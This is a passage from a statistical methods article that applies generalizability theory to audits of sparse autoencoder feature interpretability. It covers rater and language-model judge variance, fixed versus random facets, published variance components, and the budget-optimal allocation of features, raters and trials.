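Anand collected three runs of each judgment for this reason and still nearly missed the noise. The service that passed requests to the models was storing their answers, and it initially returned a copy of the earlier answer for 99.8% of the repeat judgments, which would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent. Anand caught the problem through the identification numbers on the responses, and anyone who repeats ratings through such a service should record them.

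A pilot with a single rater has a similar defect, which Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls "the problem of one". NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* explains that a facet with a single condition has no variance to estimate, and that the resulting reliability figures are biased. In the illustration, one rater's preferences among features would be indistinguishable from real differences between the features, so the feature component would appear to be .050 instead of .040, and the reliability of a single rating would appear to be .45 instead of .36.

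Some researchers only repeat trials, which is worse because it makes scores look more reliable than they are. When Kishore's simulated models rated the same texts five times with the same instructions, agreement between runs ranged from .91 to .94. But a single rating had a reliability of only .74 once the choice of model and the wording of the instructions counted as sources of error.

### From the feature to the whole model

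Everything so far concerns scores for single features, but an audit reports one figure for a whole dictionary. Schools have the same problem when students rate their teachers, because the aim is a mean for each class and differences between students are a source of error. Kane and Brennan worked out the reliability of class means in 1977, a year after Cardinet, Tourneur and Allal stated the general principle, which they named symmetry. As Shavelson and Webb report it, any facet of a design can become the object of measurement, and the investigator can reuse the same variance components.

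Features now take the place of students. Differences between features were the signal when the audit scored each one individually, but they add error to the mean because another sample would have contained different features.

The error of the mean follows from the model. Averaging all the ratings replaces each deviation $\nu$ with an average of such deviations, and the average of $n$ uncorrelated deviations with variance $\sigma^2$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$. It only remains to count how many separate draws there are of each kind. There are $n_f$ features and $n_r$ raters, and hence $n_f n_r$ pairs of the two. Since every feature has its own stimuli, there are $n_f n_s$ stimuli in total. For a crossed design this gives

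$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma^2_f}{n_f} + \frac{\sigma^2_r}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{fr}}{n_f n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{s:f}}{n_f n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{rs:f}}{n_f n_r n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_t}{n_f n_r n_s n_t}$$

The formula holds for a simple random sample of equally weighted features from a dictionary much larger than the sample. Five of the six terms have $n_f$ in the denominator, so rating more features reduces every term except $\sigma^2_r/n_r$, which comes from differences in rater strictness.

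Suppose one rater scores 1,200 features once each. The variance of the mean score is .110/1,200 + .002, or .00209, and the standard error is .046. Rater strictness, the smallest component in the table, supplies 96% of that variance. If the aim is only to estimate the average score *this* rater would give the dictionary, the rater's strictness is part of what is being estimated, so the .002 term drops out and the standard error is $\sqrt{.110/1{,}200}$, or .0096. With the same ratings, the 95% confidence interval narrows from about 9 points either side of the estimate to about 2.

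The formula $s/\sqrt{n}$ also gives .0096, because a single rater's scores have a variance of .110. Anyone who computes the standard error in this usual way therefore assumes, probably without noticing, that no other rater matters. Kane and Brennan found a similar assumption in older methods for class means, which treated one facet as random while implicitly fixing the other.

Ratings that are nearly useless for single features can thus give a precise mean. The pilot, which also has 1,200 ratings, ranks features more reliably (.79, against .36 with one rating per feature) but estimates the mean less precisely. It covers only 40 features, so the standard error of its mean is .036 even with the raters fixed. Auditors who want both a figure for the model and a list of trustworthy features therefore have two different design problems.

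Nesting can make the estimate of the mean more precise. If twelve people each rate a different hundred of the 1,200 features, strict and lenient raters partly cancel out. The rater term becomes .002/12, and the standard error falls from .046 to .016 with no extra ratings. But a feature with a low score may just have had a strict rater, and this design can't separate $\sigma^2_f$ from $\sigma^2_{fr}$.

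Using a language model to rate every live feature removes the error from sampling features, but a standard error of about .045 remains if the auditors treat the rater as one of many they could have used.

Features may also come in groups, as students come in classrooms. *The Effect of Ignoring Classroom-Level Variance in Estimating the Generalizability of School Mean Scores* examines what happens when analysts pool a school's students and ignore their classrooms. The standard errors are too small if the classrooms are a sample of possible classrooms and too large if they are the only ones of interest. In an interpretability audit, features are grouped by training run, so the error variance for a claim about a training method must also include the between-run term $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2/R$.

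### Is a language-model rater fixed or random?

A facet is fixed if the conclusions cover only the levels that the auditors used, and random if they extend to others that the auditors could have used. In Brennan's writing test, with three prompts and two raters, the reliability for ranking examinees is .74 when prompts are random. If an investigator would use the same three prompts every time, prompts are fixed and the same components give .88. The reliability is higher because an examinee's particular skill with those prompts now counts as part of what the test measures, but the investigator can't draw conclusions about other prompts.

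There is a reasonable case for treating language-model raters as fixed. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats items and prompt wordings as random but models as fixed, because researchers choose their judge models deliberately and seldom want to generalize to a population of models. That population would also be hard to define. The psychologist Jane Loevinger made a similar complaint about psychological tests in 1965, pointing out that experts select test items rather than sample them.

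Kishore treats the models as random when the claim is about capable language models in general, and as fixed when it is only about a particular panel. In the simulated data, with four prompt wordings and three models, treating the models as fixed raises the reliability for ranking from .93 to .98. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for the narrower claim that the scores describe this panel's judgments.

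Loevinger's objection can be answered without random sampling. Shavelson and Webb borrow the idea of exchangeability from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A facet can count as random if the auditors would have been equally happy to swap the levels they used for others. This condition is met by an auditor who picked one capable model because it was cheap and would have accepted two or three competitors, but not by one who picked it because it agreed best with human raters on a test set.

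Messing's formula for the variance of the mean includes a term for differences between judges, divided by the number of judges, so the confidence interval allows for new judges despite the label "fixed". Messing acknowledges that the interval is too wide for anyone who cares only about a fixed panel. In simulations of that case, the 95% intervals contained the true value 99 to 100% of the time.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, addresses the same ambiguity in benchmark questions. It treats benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which extends to similar questions outside that set, as separate quantities to estimate. Applied to raters, this distinction would make the choice between fixed and random raters part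 of choosing the estimand, as it should be. The standard error of .0096 applies to the claim that rater A gives this dictionary an average of .65, but not to the claim that the dictionary has an average interpretability of .65.

Most readers of an audit will want the second claim, because they are interested in the model and would be annoyed to learn that another capable rater gives a figure nine points lower. For them the rater is random, even though no one sampled it. Auditors with a single rater can't estimate $\sigma^2_r$, so they should name the rater and its version in the claim. With two or three raters, they can at least print each rater's average next to the overall one, much as Shavelson and Webb recommend for fixed facets. Readers will learn more from a gap between the averages than from a variance component estimated from so few raters. The named version also has to remain available,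 because no one can check a claim about a rater that its company has changed or withdrawn.

An audit cannot treat every facet as fixed. If each repetition used the same raters, stimuli and features, the error would be zero by definition, and Brennan notes that no measurement procedure is that precise.

Making the raters random doesn't protect against mistakes that they all share. Kishore simulated a shared bias by making all three models, but not the human raters, favour longer texts. The reliability figures did not show the bias, which inflated the apparent signal. The variance between texts was 1.089 for the models and .871 for the humans. Language models that rate features could also share a bias, for example towards features that fire on a single word, and only a comparison with human ratings would show it.

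### The ceiling with a single rater

Audits often compare two models, or two ways of training an autoencoder. A rater's overall strictness matters less in these comparisons because it lowers both averages. But a rater who is stricter with one than with the other distorts the difference between them.

Anand measured this effect for language models that judge chatbots. The study has 350,000 judgments, in which nine judge models scored the answers of 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, three times each. (The systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each, and one of the four question sets used a slightly different selection.) The object of measurement is the system. With $n_i$ questions and one judge, the relative error contains the system-by-judge interaction undivided, while all the other terms shrink as $n_i$ grows. With endless questions, the reliability therefore approaches

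$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}} + \sigma^2_{\text{system} \times \text{judge}}}$$

and can't exceed it. With $n_j$ judges, the interaction is divided by $n_j$, so more judges raise the ceiling and more questions do not.

The ceiling depends on which judges count as acceptable. Anand included three of the nine judges to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of another judge, accessed through a different provider. The other six were current models from two companies.

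| Question set | Ceiling, six current judges | Ceiling, all nine judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anand's screened questions | .929 | .746 |
| Arena-Hard | .918 | .792 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | .829 | .706 |
| MT-Bench | .798 | .600 |

On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, a single judge from either panel can't reach .8, a common standard for reliability, however many questions are used. With 30 questions, it takes five judges from the current panel or 25 from the wider one. On the other three sets, one current judge could be enough, given enough questions. Anand treats the six-judge panel as the main one, which seems right, since nobody would deliberately choose a weak judge. Models from one company may be less independent as judges than they look, since in a separate test with open-weight models, judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from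 the same family.

The scoring procedure matters at least as much as the panel. Anand's figures for MT-Bench come from a general-purpose rubric. Using MT-Bench's own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers for some questions raised the ceiling from .623 to .798 on matched material with eight judges.

The largest change came from asking judges which of two answers was better. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline on 24 questions, and 11 of the systems remained in the final analysis. The ceiling was .986, with a 95% interval from .934 to 1. Anand reused answers from the main study but had far fewer systems, so the estimate is less precise. Some were also old and weak, which makes the systems easier to tell apart, but without the oldest the ceiling was still between .954 and .974. Judges seem to agree much more about which answer is better than about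 what score it deserves. They are biased towards the answer they see first, by 8.6 percentage points in win rate, so each comparison has to run in both orders.

In an interpretability audit, the systems are the models under comparison (or their dictionaries), and the questions are features. Let $\sigma^2_m$ be the variance of the true average scores between models and $\sigma^2_{mr}$ the variance from the model-by-rater interaction. With one rater, the reliability can't exceed $\sigma^2_m/(\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mr})$, however many features are scored. An interaction could arise if one dictionary had many features for computer code and the rater was unusually good at code.

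In the illustration, the rater variance of .002 came from a single dictionary, which is the problem of one again. It mixes general strictness with strictness towards that dictionary in particular. Suppose the first part is .0016 and the second .0004 (also invented). When the same rater scores 1,200 features from each of two models, the first part cancels, and the standard error of the difference is

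$$\sqrt{2\left(.0004 + \frac{.110}{1{,}200}\right)} = .031$$

Even with an unlimited number of features, the standard error would be .028, so this rater could not reliably detect a true difference of 3 points between the models. If each model had a different rater, the raters' errors would not cancel and the standard error would be .065. A reader who compares the headline figures of two separate audits is in roughly this position.

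If the models' true averages had a standard deviation of 3 points, the ceiling would be .69 (.0009/.0013) with one rater and .82 with two. But an audit of only two models cannot estimate $\sigma^2_m$ well, and Anand's estimate of the equivalent component was very imprecise even with 42 systems. The standard error of the difference does not depend on $\sigma^2_m$, so it is the better number to report.

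Raters could also compare pairs of features, one from each model, and say which is easier to explain. The ceiling might not rise as much as it did for chatbot answers, because two unrelated features have less in common than two answers to the same question. The comparisons would also show only which model's features are easier to explain. Both dictionaries could be mostly uninterpretable, so an audit that has to report a level of interpretability still needs scores.

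## How large each source of variance is for feature scores

The variance components in the illustration are invented, and few measured ones exist. The most complete set is in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), in which van der Ben, Roch and colleagues scored the same autoencoder features repeatedly, changing one part of the automated procedure at a time.

The experiments used one layer each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Each experiment started with randomly chosen features and kept those that fired strongly enough. The target was about 250 features per experiment, though one had only 159. Google's Gemini Flash explained each feature from up to ten passages, then scored the explanation by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

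The first experiment varied the corpus, comparing the Pile, a mixed collection on which both autoencoders had been trained, with web pages from C4, Wikipedia articles and computer code. The second kept the Pile but drew ten passages at random, five times, from the 100 on which the feature fired most strongly. The third used GPT-4o mini to write the explanations, and the fourth reworded each explanation three times. The fifth compared three types of autoencoder.

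For each change, van der Ben and colleagues report an intraclass correlation, which is the reliability of a single score when only that condition varies. They call values below .5 poor and values of at least .75 good. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draw of passages | −.02 / −.05 | .18 / .07 | .35 / .16 | −.01 / −.08 |
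| Corpus | .03 / .16 | .15 / .41 | .08 / .02 | .12 / .11 |
| Explainer | .57 / .44 | .75 / .85 | .30 / .13 | .48 / .29 |
| Wording | .86 / .93 | .82 / .93 | .24 / .27 | .65 / .85 |

Rewording an explanation hardly changes simulation or detection scores, and detection scores also stay fairly stable with a new explainer. However, a feature's simulation score on one draw of passages barely predicts its score on the next. Fuzzing scores are unreliable throughout, even when only the wording changes. The figures for rewording may be slightly too high because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. With paraphrases from GPT-4o mini, the figure for purity on Pythia fell from .65 to .46, though those for simulation and detection stayed near .8 or above.

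Nobody repeated a rating under identical conditions, so every row contains some trial noise. For simulation, this noise must be small, because the wording experiment kept the test passages fixed and only 7 to 14% of the variance, trial noise included, came from anything other than the features. On a different task, verifying answers, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten repeated ratings by one model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because the model mostly gave the same rating each time.

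### The full decomposition

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much variance each source contributes. The appendix gives these percentages, again with Pythia first:

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Autoencoder type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
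| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

For Pythia, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores and 67% in purity scores according to the main text, but 50% and 63% according to the appendix. The draw is the largest source of variance for both scores in both sets of figures.

A bigger problem is that the paper calls the percentages shares of total variance, but each row adds up to about 100 without the differences between features. The draw therefore accounts for half of the variance left after excluding those differences, not half of the total variance in scores. The published model also has no residual and no term for a feature that does unusually well on one particular draw, so it is unclear where the noise in individual scores is counted.

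Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the procedure contributes more variance than the type of autoencoder, but they compare the sum of four sources with a single source, and they did not measure all the sources in the same way. They could follow each feature from corpus to corpus, but different autoencoders have different features, so they could compare types only by their averages. On Pythia, the average simulation scores of the three types were .60, .68 and .76. The variance between those averages is .006, compared with .004 between the averages for the four corpora, yet the autoencoder type's share in the table is 2% and the corpus's share is 38%. The corpus share presumably includes changes in individual features, which the autoencoder share cannot. For an audit that compares two averages, the type of autoencoder may matter as much as the corpus.

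The percentages are also rough. They come from two explainers, three autoencoder types, four corpora and five draws, all fewer than the eight levels needed according to Shavelson and Webb's simulations. The design was only partly crossed, and van der Ben and colleagues call the estimates approximate. They don't claim that the result extends to other layers or scorers.

### Why rankings can fail while averages hold

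Detection on Pythia is the clearest case. Its average was between .611 and .629 on all five draws, while its intraclass correlation was only .18. The errors in single scores largely cancel when averaged over 239 features, but they still make the ranking of features unreliable.

The ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw shared fewer than one feature with the top ten on another. Two random sets of ten from the 239 features would share 0.4 on average, and the overlap for simulation scores was no higher than that. After rewording, the top-ten lists for detection typically shared nine features.

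The scoring method also makes it harder to tell features apart. With ten passages that activate the feature and ten that do not, a detection score can only change in steps of .05, and the standard deviation between features was only .05 to .06. Most features are therefore within a step or two of one another, and many must be tied. A low score is also weak evidence against a feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Tian, Tian and Hu examined features that had low automated scores but fired reliably on new text of the relevant kind, and found that most of these low scores reflected noise in the scoring.

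Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable across most conditions, which is true for detection and fuzzing but not for simulation. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from .567 on code to .705 on the Pile, with standard errors of only .02 to .03. Most of this gap is due to code, and without it the averages range from .663 to .705.

The draws moved the average much further:

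| Average simulation score | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | .21 | .27 | .52 | .08 | −.12 |
| Apertus | .15 | .21 | .46 | .09 | −.13 |

The five averages over 239 features differ by more than .6, and in almost the same way for two models that have no features in common. If each feature's passages had been drawn independently at random, the averages would differ by a few hundredths. Average purity scores follow a shared pattern too. Something about each draw must have affected nearly all features at once. One likely cause is a random seed reused for every feature, which would pick passages of the same ranks in the same order for each one. If the scorer tends to give higher numbers to earlier passages, it would be right about most features on one draw and wrong about most on another.

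The published averages, standard deviations and intraclass correlation imply these approximate components for simulation on Pythia:

| Component | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable differences between features | .009 | 7% |
| Shifts that affect all features on a draw | .057 | 44% |
| Changes specific to one feature on one draw, and noise | .063 | 49% |

In the illustration, the features supplied 36% of the variance, which now looks generous for this kind of score.

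The intraclass correlation of −.02 that Van der Ben and colleagues report counts a shift in all the scores as disagreement, even though such a shift doesn't change the ranking. It therefore doesn't show, as they conclude, that rankings from repeated draws are less consistent than chance. With these shifts split out, the reliability for ranking is .009/(.009 + .063), or about .12, on Pythia and about .04 on Apertus. Rankings from a single draw are still close to useless. On Pythia, one would have to average seven draws per feature to reach a reliability of .5, and 28 to reach .8.

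For the average, the shifts are the main danger. If one draw affects all 239 features in the same way, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{.057 + \frac{.009 + .063}{239}} = .24$$

and rating more features won't reduce it. If every feature gets its own independent draw, all three components shrink with the number of features, and the standard error falls to $\sqrt{.129/239}$, or .023. Auditors should therefore use a new seed for each feature and shuffle the order of the passages, which costs nothing.

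Reading the explanations would not have revealed how much the simulation scores varied. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same sentence about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores ranged from −.18 to .73. The detection score was .65 every time.

As a safeguard, van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the scoring on several draws. They ask for an intraclass correlation of at least .5 and top-ranked lists that overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. This is a sensible test for an audit that picks out individual features. An audit that reports an average can fail the test and still be accurate, as with detection, so it should report the average for each draw instead.

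### When variation by corpus is error

When a feature's score changes between Wikipedia and computer code, the score may be noisy, or the feature may behave differently on the two. One Pythia feature got an explanation about bacterial species on the Pile, with a simulation score of .87, and one about computer viruses on code, with a score of .79. Both explanations seem to describe part of a broader concept of infection. Another feature scored .81 on the Pile, where its explanation was about products and services, and .44 on Wikipedia, where its explanation was about disclosures and directives.

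Whether such a change counts as error depends on the estimand. An audit of the mass share names its corpus, because the weights come from it. The corpus is then a fixed facet, and a different result on other text is a fact about the features. If the auditors claim instead that the model's features are interpretable on text in general, their corpus is one of many they could have used, and its effect on the average is error. The four simulation averages on Pythia have a standard deviation of .06. Taken at face value, that is the standard error from using a single corpus, however many features the auditors rate. (Nobody sampled the four corpora at random, and leaving out code would make the figure much smaller.)

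Van der Ben and colleagues argue that much of the variation in individual features' scores must be noise, since the scores agree poorly even between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. The experiment with repeated draws supports their argument. If a feature's simulation score does not replicate within the Pile, its failure to replicate on Wikipedia is not evidence that the feature is domain-specific.

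Auditors would need at least two independent sets of passages from each corpus to separate the two explanations. Disagreement between sets from the same corpus is noise, and only the additional disagreement between corpora can reflect the features. The corpus experiment had only one set per corpus, so it could not separate the explanations.

The comparison also left out features that did not fire in all four corpora, keeping 190 of the 258 on Pythia. The corpus matters most for the excluded features, such as any that fire only on code, so the true differences between corpora may be larger than the reported ones. Requiring ten activating passages, a filter much like the one in the ScopeSAE comparison, would have cut the Apertus set from 264 features to 130.

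### The range of activations

The strength of the activations that raters see also affects the score. In the intruder-detection study, Paulo and Belrose sorted each feature's activations into ten equal groups by strength and took each puzzle's activating passages from a single group. Raters were 65% accurate overall and 78% accurate on the strongest activations. An audit that used only passages with the strongest activations would report a score 13 points higher for the same features and raters.

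Language models show the same dependence, with accuracy up to 20 points higher in the strongest group than in the weakest. Accuracy for the most interpretable features stayed above 75% in every group, while accuracy for the others fell more steeply. The range of activations can therefore change the differences between features as well as overall accuracy. Human scores and Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of .85, but both followed the same sampling scheme, so their agreement doesn't make the choice of range less important.

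For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed people example images for a unit, then asked which of two other images activated it more strongly. The units were parts of the image models themselves, not autoencoder features. People were right about 80% of the time when the two images were the most extreme in the dataset, but accuracy dropped sharply when the images were slightly less extreme, at the 99th percentile of activation. Units that were easy to interpret with the most extreme images often weren't with less extreme ones.

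Auditors therefore have to state the range of activations as part of the estimand. The simulation scores on Pythia may show the same effect. They averaged .71 with the ten strongest passages from the Pile but .19 over the five draws from the top 100. Part of that drop could occur simply because correlations tend to be lower when the activations to be predicted are all similar.

### How much raters differ

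No human study of autoencoder features appears to have published separate estimates of rater variance and feature variance. Several studies used more than one rater, but either their design or their analysis does not separate the two.

In some studies, no two raters independently scored the same feature. For *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a paper on a newer type of autoencoder, five people each rated one feature from each of 81 autoencoders. Their averages would show who was strict, but with only one rater per feature, we can't tell how much of a single feature's score reflects the feature and how much reflects the rater. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used much the same design. Kissane and colleagues had two raters who inspected the features together, so there is no disagreement to analyse.

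Other studies have overlapping ratings but report only agreement or averages. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two language models rated images generated for 100 features of a vision autoencoder. The published results compare ways of generating the images but do not split the variance by source. Paulo and Belrose report a correlation of .87 between two people on 40 features, which is surprisingly high for scores based on only three to five puzzles per feature. The two people may well have solved the same puzzles, in which case the correlation partly reflects which puzzles were hard.

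The most useful estimate comes from *From Input to Output* (2026), in which two researchers independently rated the plausibility of explanations for the same 40 features. Their quadratic-weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large differences more than small ones, was .84. This statistic is nearly equivalent to an intraclass correlation that counts differences in strictness as error, so roughly 16% of the variance in a single rating came from differences in strictness, differences of opinion and noise combined. The other 84% includes variance from the explanations and examples, which were the same for both raters, as well as from the features themselves. This split is based on only two raters, both specialists, and could be quite different for another pair.

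Ratings would probably vary more among less experienced raters. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports ratings by crowdworkers, who gave random features an average of 52.8 out of 100, and notes that a truly random sample of annotators would probably vary more. For neurons in vision models, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a way of pooling noisy ratings that reaches the same accuracy with about a fifth as many. Such a large reduction is possible only if individual ratings are very noisy.

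The evidence on language-model raters is incomplete too, since van der Ben and colleagues used the same scorer throughout. When Paulo and Belrose gave the intruder task to five models, the scores of the four larger ones correlated with each other at .85 to .91 across features, but those of the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, correlated with the others at only .58 to .65. In *C²R* (2026), replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 as the judge gave scores that correlated with the originals at more than .81. But correlations don't measure differences in strictness, which shift the average score. Puri and colleagues compared the ratings themselves. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as GPT-4o to 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to the concept, 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing the concept, and 45% of those it rated as partly expressing it.

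Zimmermann and colleagues published the best available data for separating differences between people from differences between components. Of their more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed their quality checks. Thirty people judged each unit, and each person judged 40 units, so the ratings overlap enough to estimate how much people differ in skill and how much units differ in difficulty. Nobody saw the same unit twice, so a person's particular trouble with one unit can't be separated from chance. A comparable dataset for autoencoder features would need the same overlap, plus a few repeated ratings.

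## Dividing a fixed budget among features, raters, stimuli and trials

Auditors who know the variance components, even roughly, can use them to decide what to buy. Suppose they can afford 1,200 judgments, every judgment costs the same, and nothing else costs anything. With the illustration's components and raters treated as random, the possible designs differ a great deal:

| How the 1,200 judgments are spent | Standard error of the mean |
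| --- | --- |
| 30 features, 1 rater, 40 trials on the same passages | .071 |
| 30 features, 1 rater, 40 sets of passages per feature | .061 |
| 1,200 features, 1 rater | .046 |
| 200 features, 6 raters who all rate every feature on the same passages | .027 |
| 200 features, 6 raters who all rate every feature on their own passages | .024 |
| 1,200 features, 6 raters with 200 different features each | .021 |

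Another trial averages out only trial noise. A new set of passages also averages out differences in passage difficulty, and a new feature averages out both of these as well as differences between features. If each requires one judgment, adding a feature is always the best use of it for an audit that reports an average, except that only new raters can average out differences in rater strictness.

### The best crossed design

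A D-study for the mean is a minimisation problem: find the numbers of features and raters that make the variance as small as possible without exceeding the budget. If all the raters see the same single set of passages for each feature, the variance formula for the mean has three terms:

$$V = \frac{A}{n_f} + \frac{B}{n_r} + \frac{C}{n_f n_r}$$

Here $A = \sigma^2_f + \sigma^2_{s:f} = .070$ is the variance that only more features can reduce, $B = \sigma^2_r = .002$ is the variance that only more raters can reduce, and $C = \sigma^2_{fr} + \sigma^2_{rs:f} + \sigma^2_t = .040$ is the variance that more of either can reduce.

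When the number of judgments $N = n_f n_r$ is fixed, the last term is a constant. The product of the other two is also constant, at $AB/N$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that for positive numbers

$$(p + q)(u + v) \ge \left(\sqrt{pu} + \sqrt{qv}\right)^2$$

with equality only if $p/u = q/v$. Putting $p = v = A/n_f$ and $q = u = B/n_r$ gives

$$\frac{A}{n_f} + \frac{B}{n_r} \ge 2\sqrt{\frac{AB}{N}}$$

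The two sides are equal when $A/n_f = B/n_r$. In the best design, features and raters therefore contribute the same amount of error, and

$$n_f = \sqrt{\frac{NA}{B}}, \qquad n_r = \sqrt{\frac{NB}{A}}$$

For the illustration, this gives 205 features and 5.9 raters. Using 200 features and 6 raters gives practically the same standard error. Sanders and Eggen (1991), in *The Optimum Allocation Of Measurements In Balanced Random Effects Models*, derive the same kind of rule with a Lagrange multiplier, by setting the derivatives of $V + \lambda(n_f n_r - N)$ to zero. They apply it to examinees whose answers are marked by several raters, but the algebra doesn't depend on what the facets are.

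Under this formula, the smallest possible variance is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the standard error falls with the fourth root of the number of judgments. Halving the error of the best crossed design therefore takes about sixteen times as many judgments, because the auditors need both more features and more raters, and must collect judgments for every combination.

### Set-up and recruiting costs

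Judgments are seldom the only cost. Someone has to collect passages for each feature, and human raters need to be found and trained. Let $c_f$ be the set-up cost of a feature, $c_r$ the recruiting cost of a rater and $c$ the cost of a judgment. With a budget $K$, the constraint is

$$c_f n_f + c_r n_r + c\, n_f n_r = K$$

Sanders (1991), in *Alternative Solutions For Optimization Problems In Generalizability Theory*, solves this problem with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which survey statisticians had used for similar problems since the 1950s. The trick is to divide the constraint by the number of judgments and use the result to eliminate the term with $C$. This leaves

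$$V = \frac{A'}{n_f} + \frac{B'}{n_r} + \frac{cC}{K}, \qquad A' = A + \frac{c_r C}{K}, \quad B' = B + \frac{c_f C}{K}$$

One can also rearrange the constraint into a product with a fixed value:

$$\left(\frac{K}{n_f} - c_f\right)\left(\frac{K}{n_r} - c_r\right) = cK + c_f c_r$$

The problem now has the same form as before, a weighted sum of two quantities whose product is fixed. The weighted sum is smallest when its two parts are equal, which gives

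$$n_f = \frac{K}{c_f + \sqrt{(cK + c_f c_r)\,B'/A'}}, \qquad n_r = \frac{K}{c_r + \sqrt{(cK + c_f c_r)\,A'/B'}}$$

Suppose setting up a feature costs as much as 2 judgments, recruiting a rater costs as much as 40, and the budget equals the cost of 1,200 judgments. The best crossed design then has 148 features and 4.8 raters.

Formulas for the best number of questions and raters can give fractions, and rounding each number to the nearest integer can exceed the budget. Sanders, Theunissen and Baas (1989), in *Maximizing the coefficient of generalizability under the constraint of limited resources*, work through an example with essay questions at $40 each, $80 for one rater to mark everyone's answers to one question, and a budget of $3,000. The formulas give 8.8 questions and 3.8 raters, but 9 questions and 4 raters would cost $3,240. They use branch and bound, which splits the problem into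 one version with at most 8 questions and another with at least 9. It solves each version, splits again wherever the number of raters is not whole, and drops any branch that exceeds the budget. The answer is 8 questions and 4 raters, for $2,880.

An audit with two facets hardly needs the procedure today. For each possible number of raters, one can calculate how many features the remaining money buys. In the invented example, 5 raters and 142 features give a standard error of .0308, while 4 raters and 173 features give .0310.

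Differences this small are typical near the optimum. When Sanders and colleagues cut spending by a quarter, from $2,880 to $2,160, the reliability of the essay test fell only from .834 to .802. Sanders and Eggen, using a slightly different cost function, found an exact tie between 9 questions with 4 raters and 12 questions with 3. Auditors can therefore choose between designs near the optimum on practical grounds, such as how many raters are available.

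### Different features for different raters

The crossed design is wasteful when only the mean matters. In the design with 200 features and 6 raters, five of every six judgments go to a feature that another rater has already judged. They help to average out strictness, but the sample still contains only 200 features. If each of the six raters judges 200 features of their own, the same money covers 1,200 features and averages out strictness just as well:

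$$V = \frac{.110}{1{,}200} + \frac{.002}{6} = .000425$$

The standard error is .021, compared with .027. A crossed design would need more than twice as many judgments to match it.

With set-up and recruiting costs included, the total cost of this nested design is a simple sum, $(c_f + c)n_f + c_r n_r$, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality applies directly. The best number of features or raters is proportional to the square root of its variance divided by its cost, which is $\sqrt{(A + C)/(c_f + c)}$ for features and $\sqrt{B/c_r}$ for raters. At the costs in the example, 266 features and 10 raters fit the budget and give a standard error of .025, compared with .031 for the best crossed design.

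When setting up a feature is expensive, a second rating of the same feature can be worthwhile because it reuses passages the auditors have already paid for. With the illustration's components, a second rating breaks even when setting up a feature costs 3.5 times as much as a judgment. If each rater needs ten minutes to get to know a feature before judging it, that time counts toward the cost of the judgment, because a second rater would need it too.

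Language models cost almost nothing to recruit as raters, but an auditor may have only three capable ones to choose from. If the variance in strictness between models is .002, those differences alone leave a standard error of √(.002/3), or .026, and more judgments from the same three models can't reduce it. The models should still rate different features if the budget allows few ratings.

Nesting hides where the variance comes from and also makes the raters harder to compare, since differences between their averages partly reflect the different features they saw. A small overlap solves most of this. Suppose all six raters judge the same 20 features and each also judges 180 others that no one else sees, again for 1,200 judgments in total. The standard error of the plain average is still .021, and the ratings of the shared features show whether one rater is much stricter than the others.

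### Breadth and depth in an image model

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used real ratings to test the choice between more units and more judgments per unit. Their paper, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, compares how well people understand six image models. They first ran a pilot on 80 neurons from one model, DINOv2, and found an average score of .5555. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the data 200 times for each design and recording how much the average varied.

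| Simulated design | Standard deviation of the average |
| --- | --- |
| 10 neurons | .029 |
| 30 neurons | .014 |
| 60 neurons | .006 |
| 1 image and 1 trial per neuron | .038 |
| 1 image and 3 trials per neuron | .028 |
| 10 images and 1 trial per neuron | .008 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that breadth matters more, since the average over 60 neurons is already very close to the reference. But the reference is the average of the same 80 neurons. If one draws $n$ neurons from a set of $N$ without putting any back, the standard deviation of their average is

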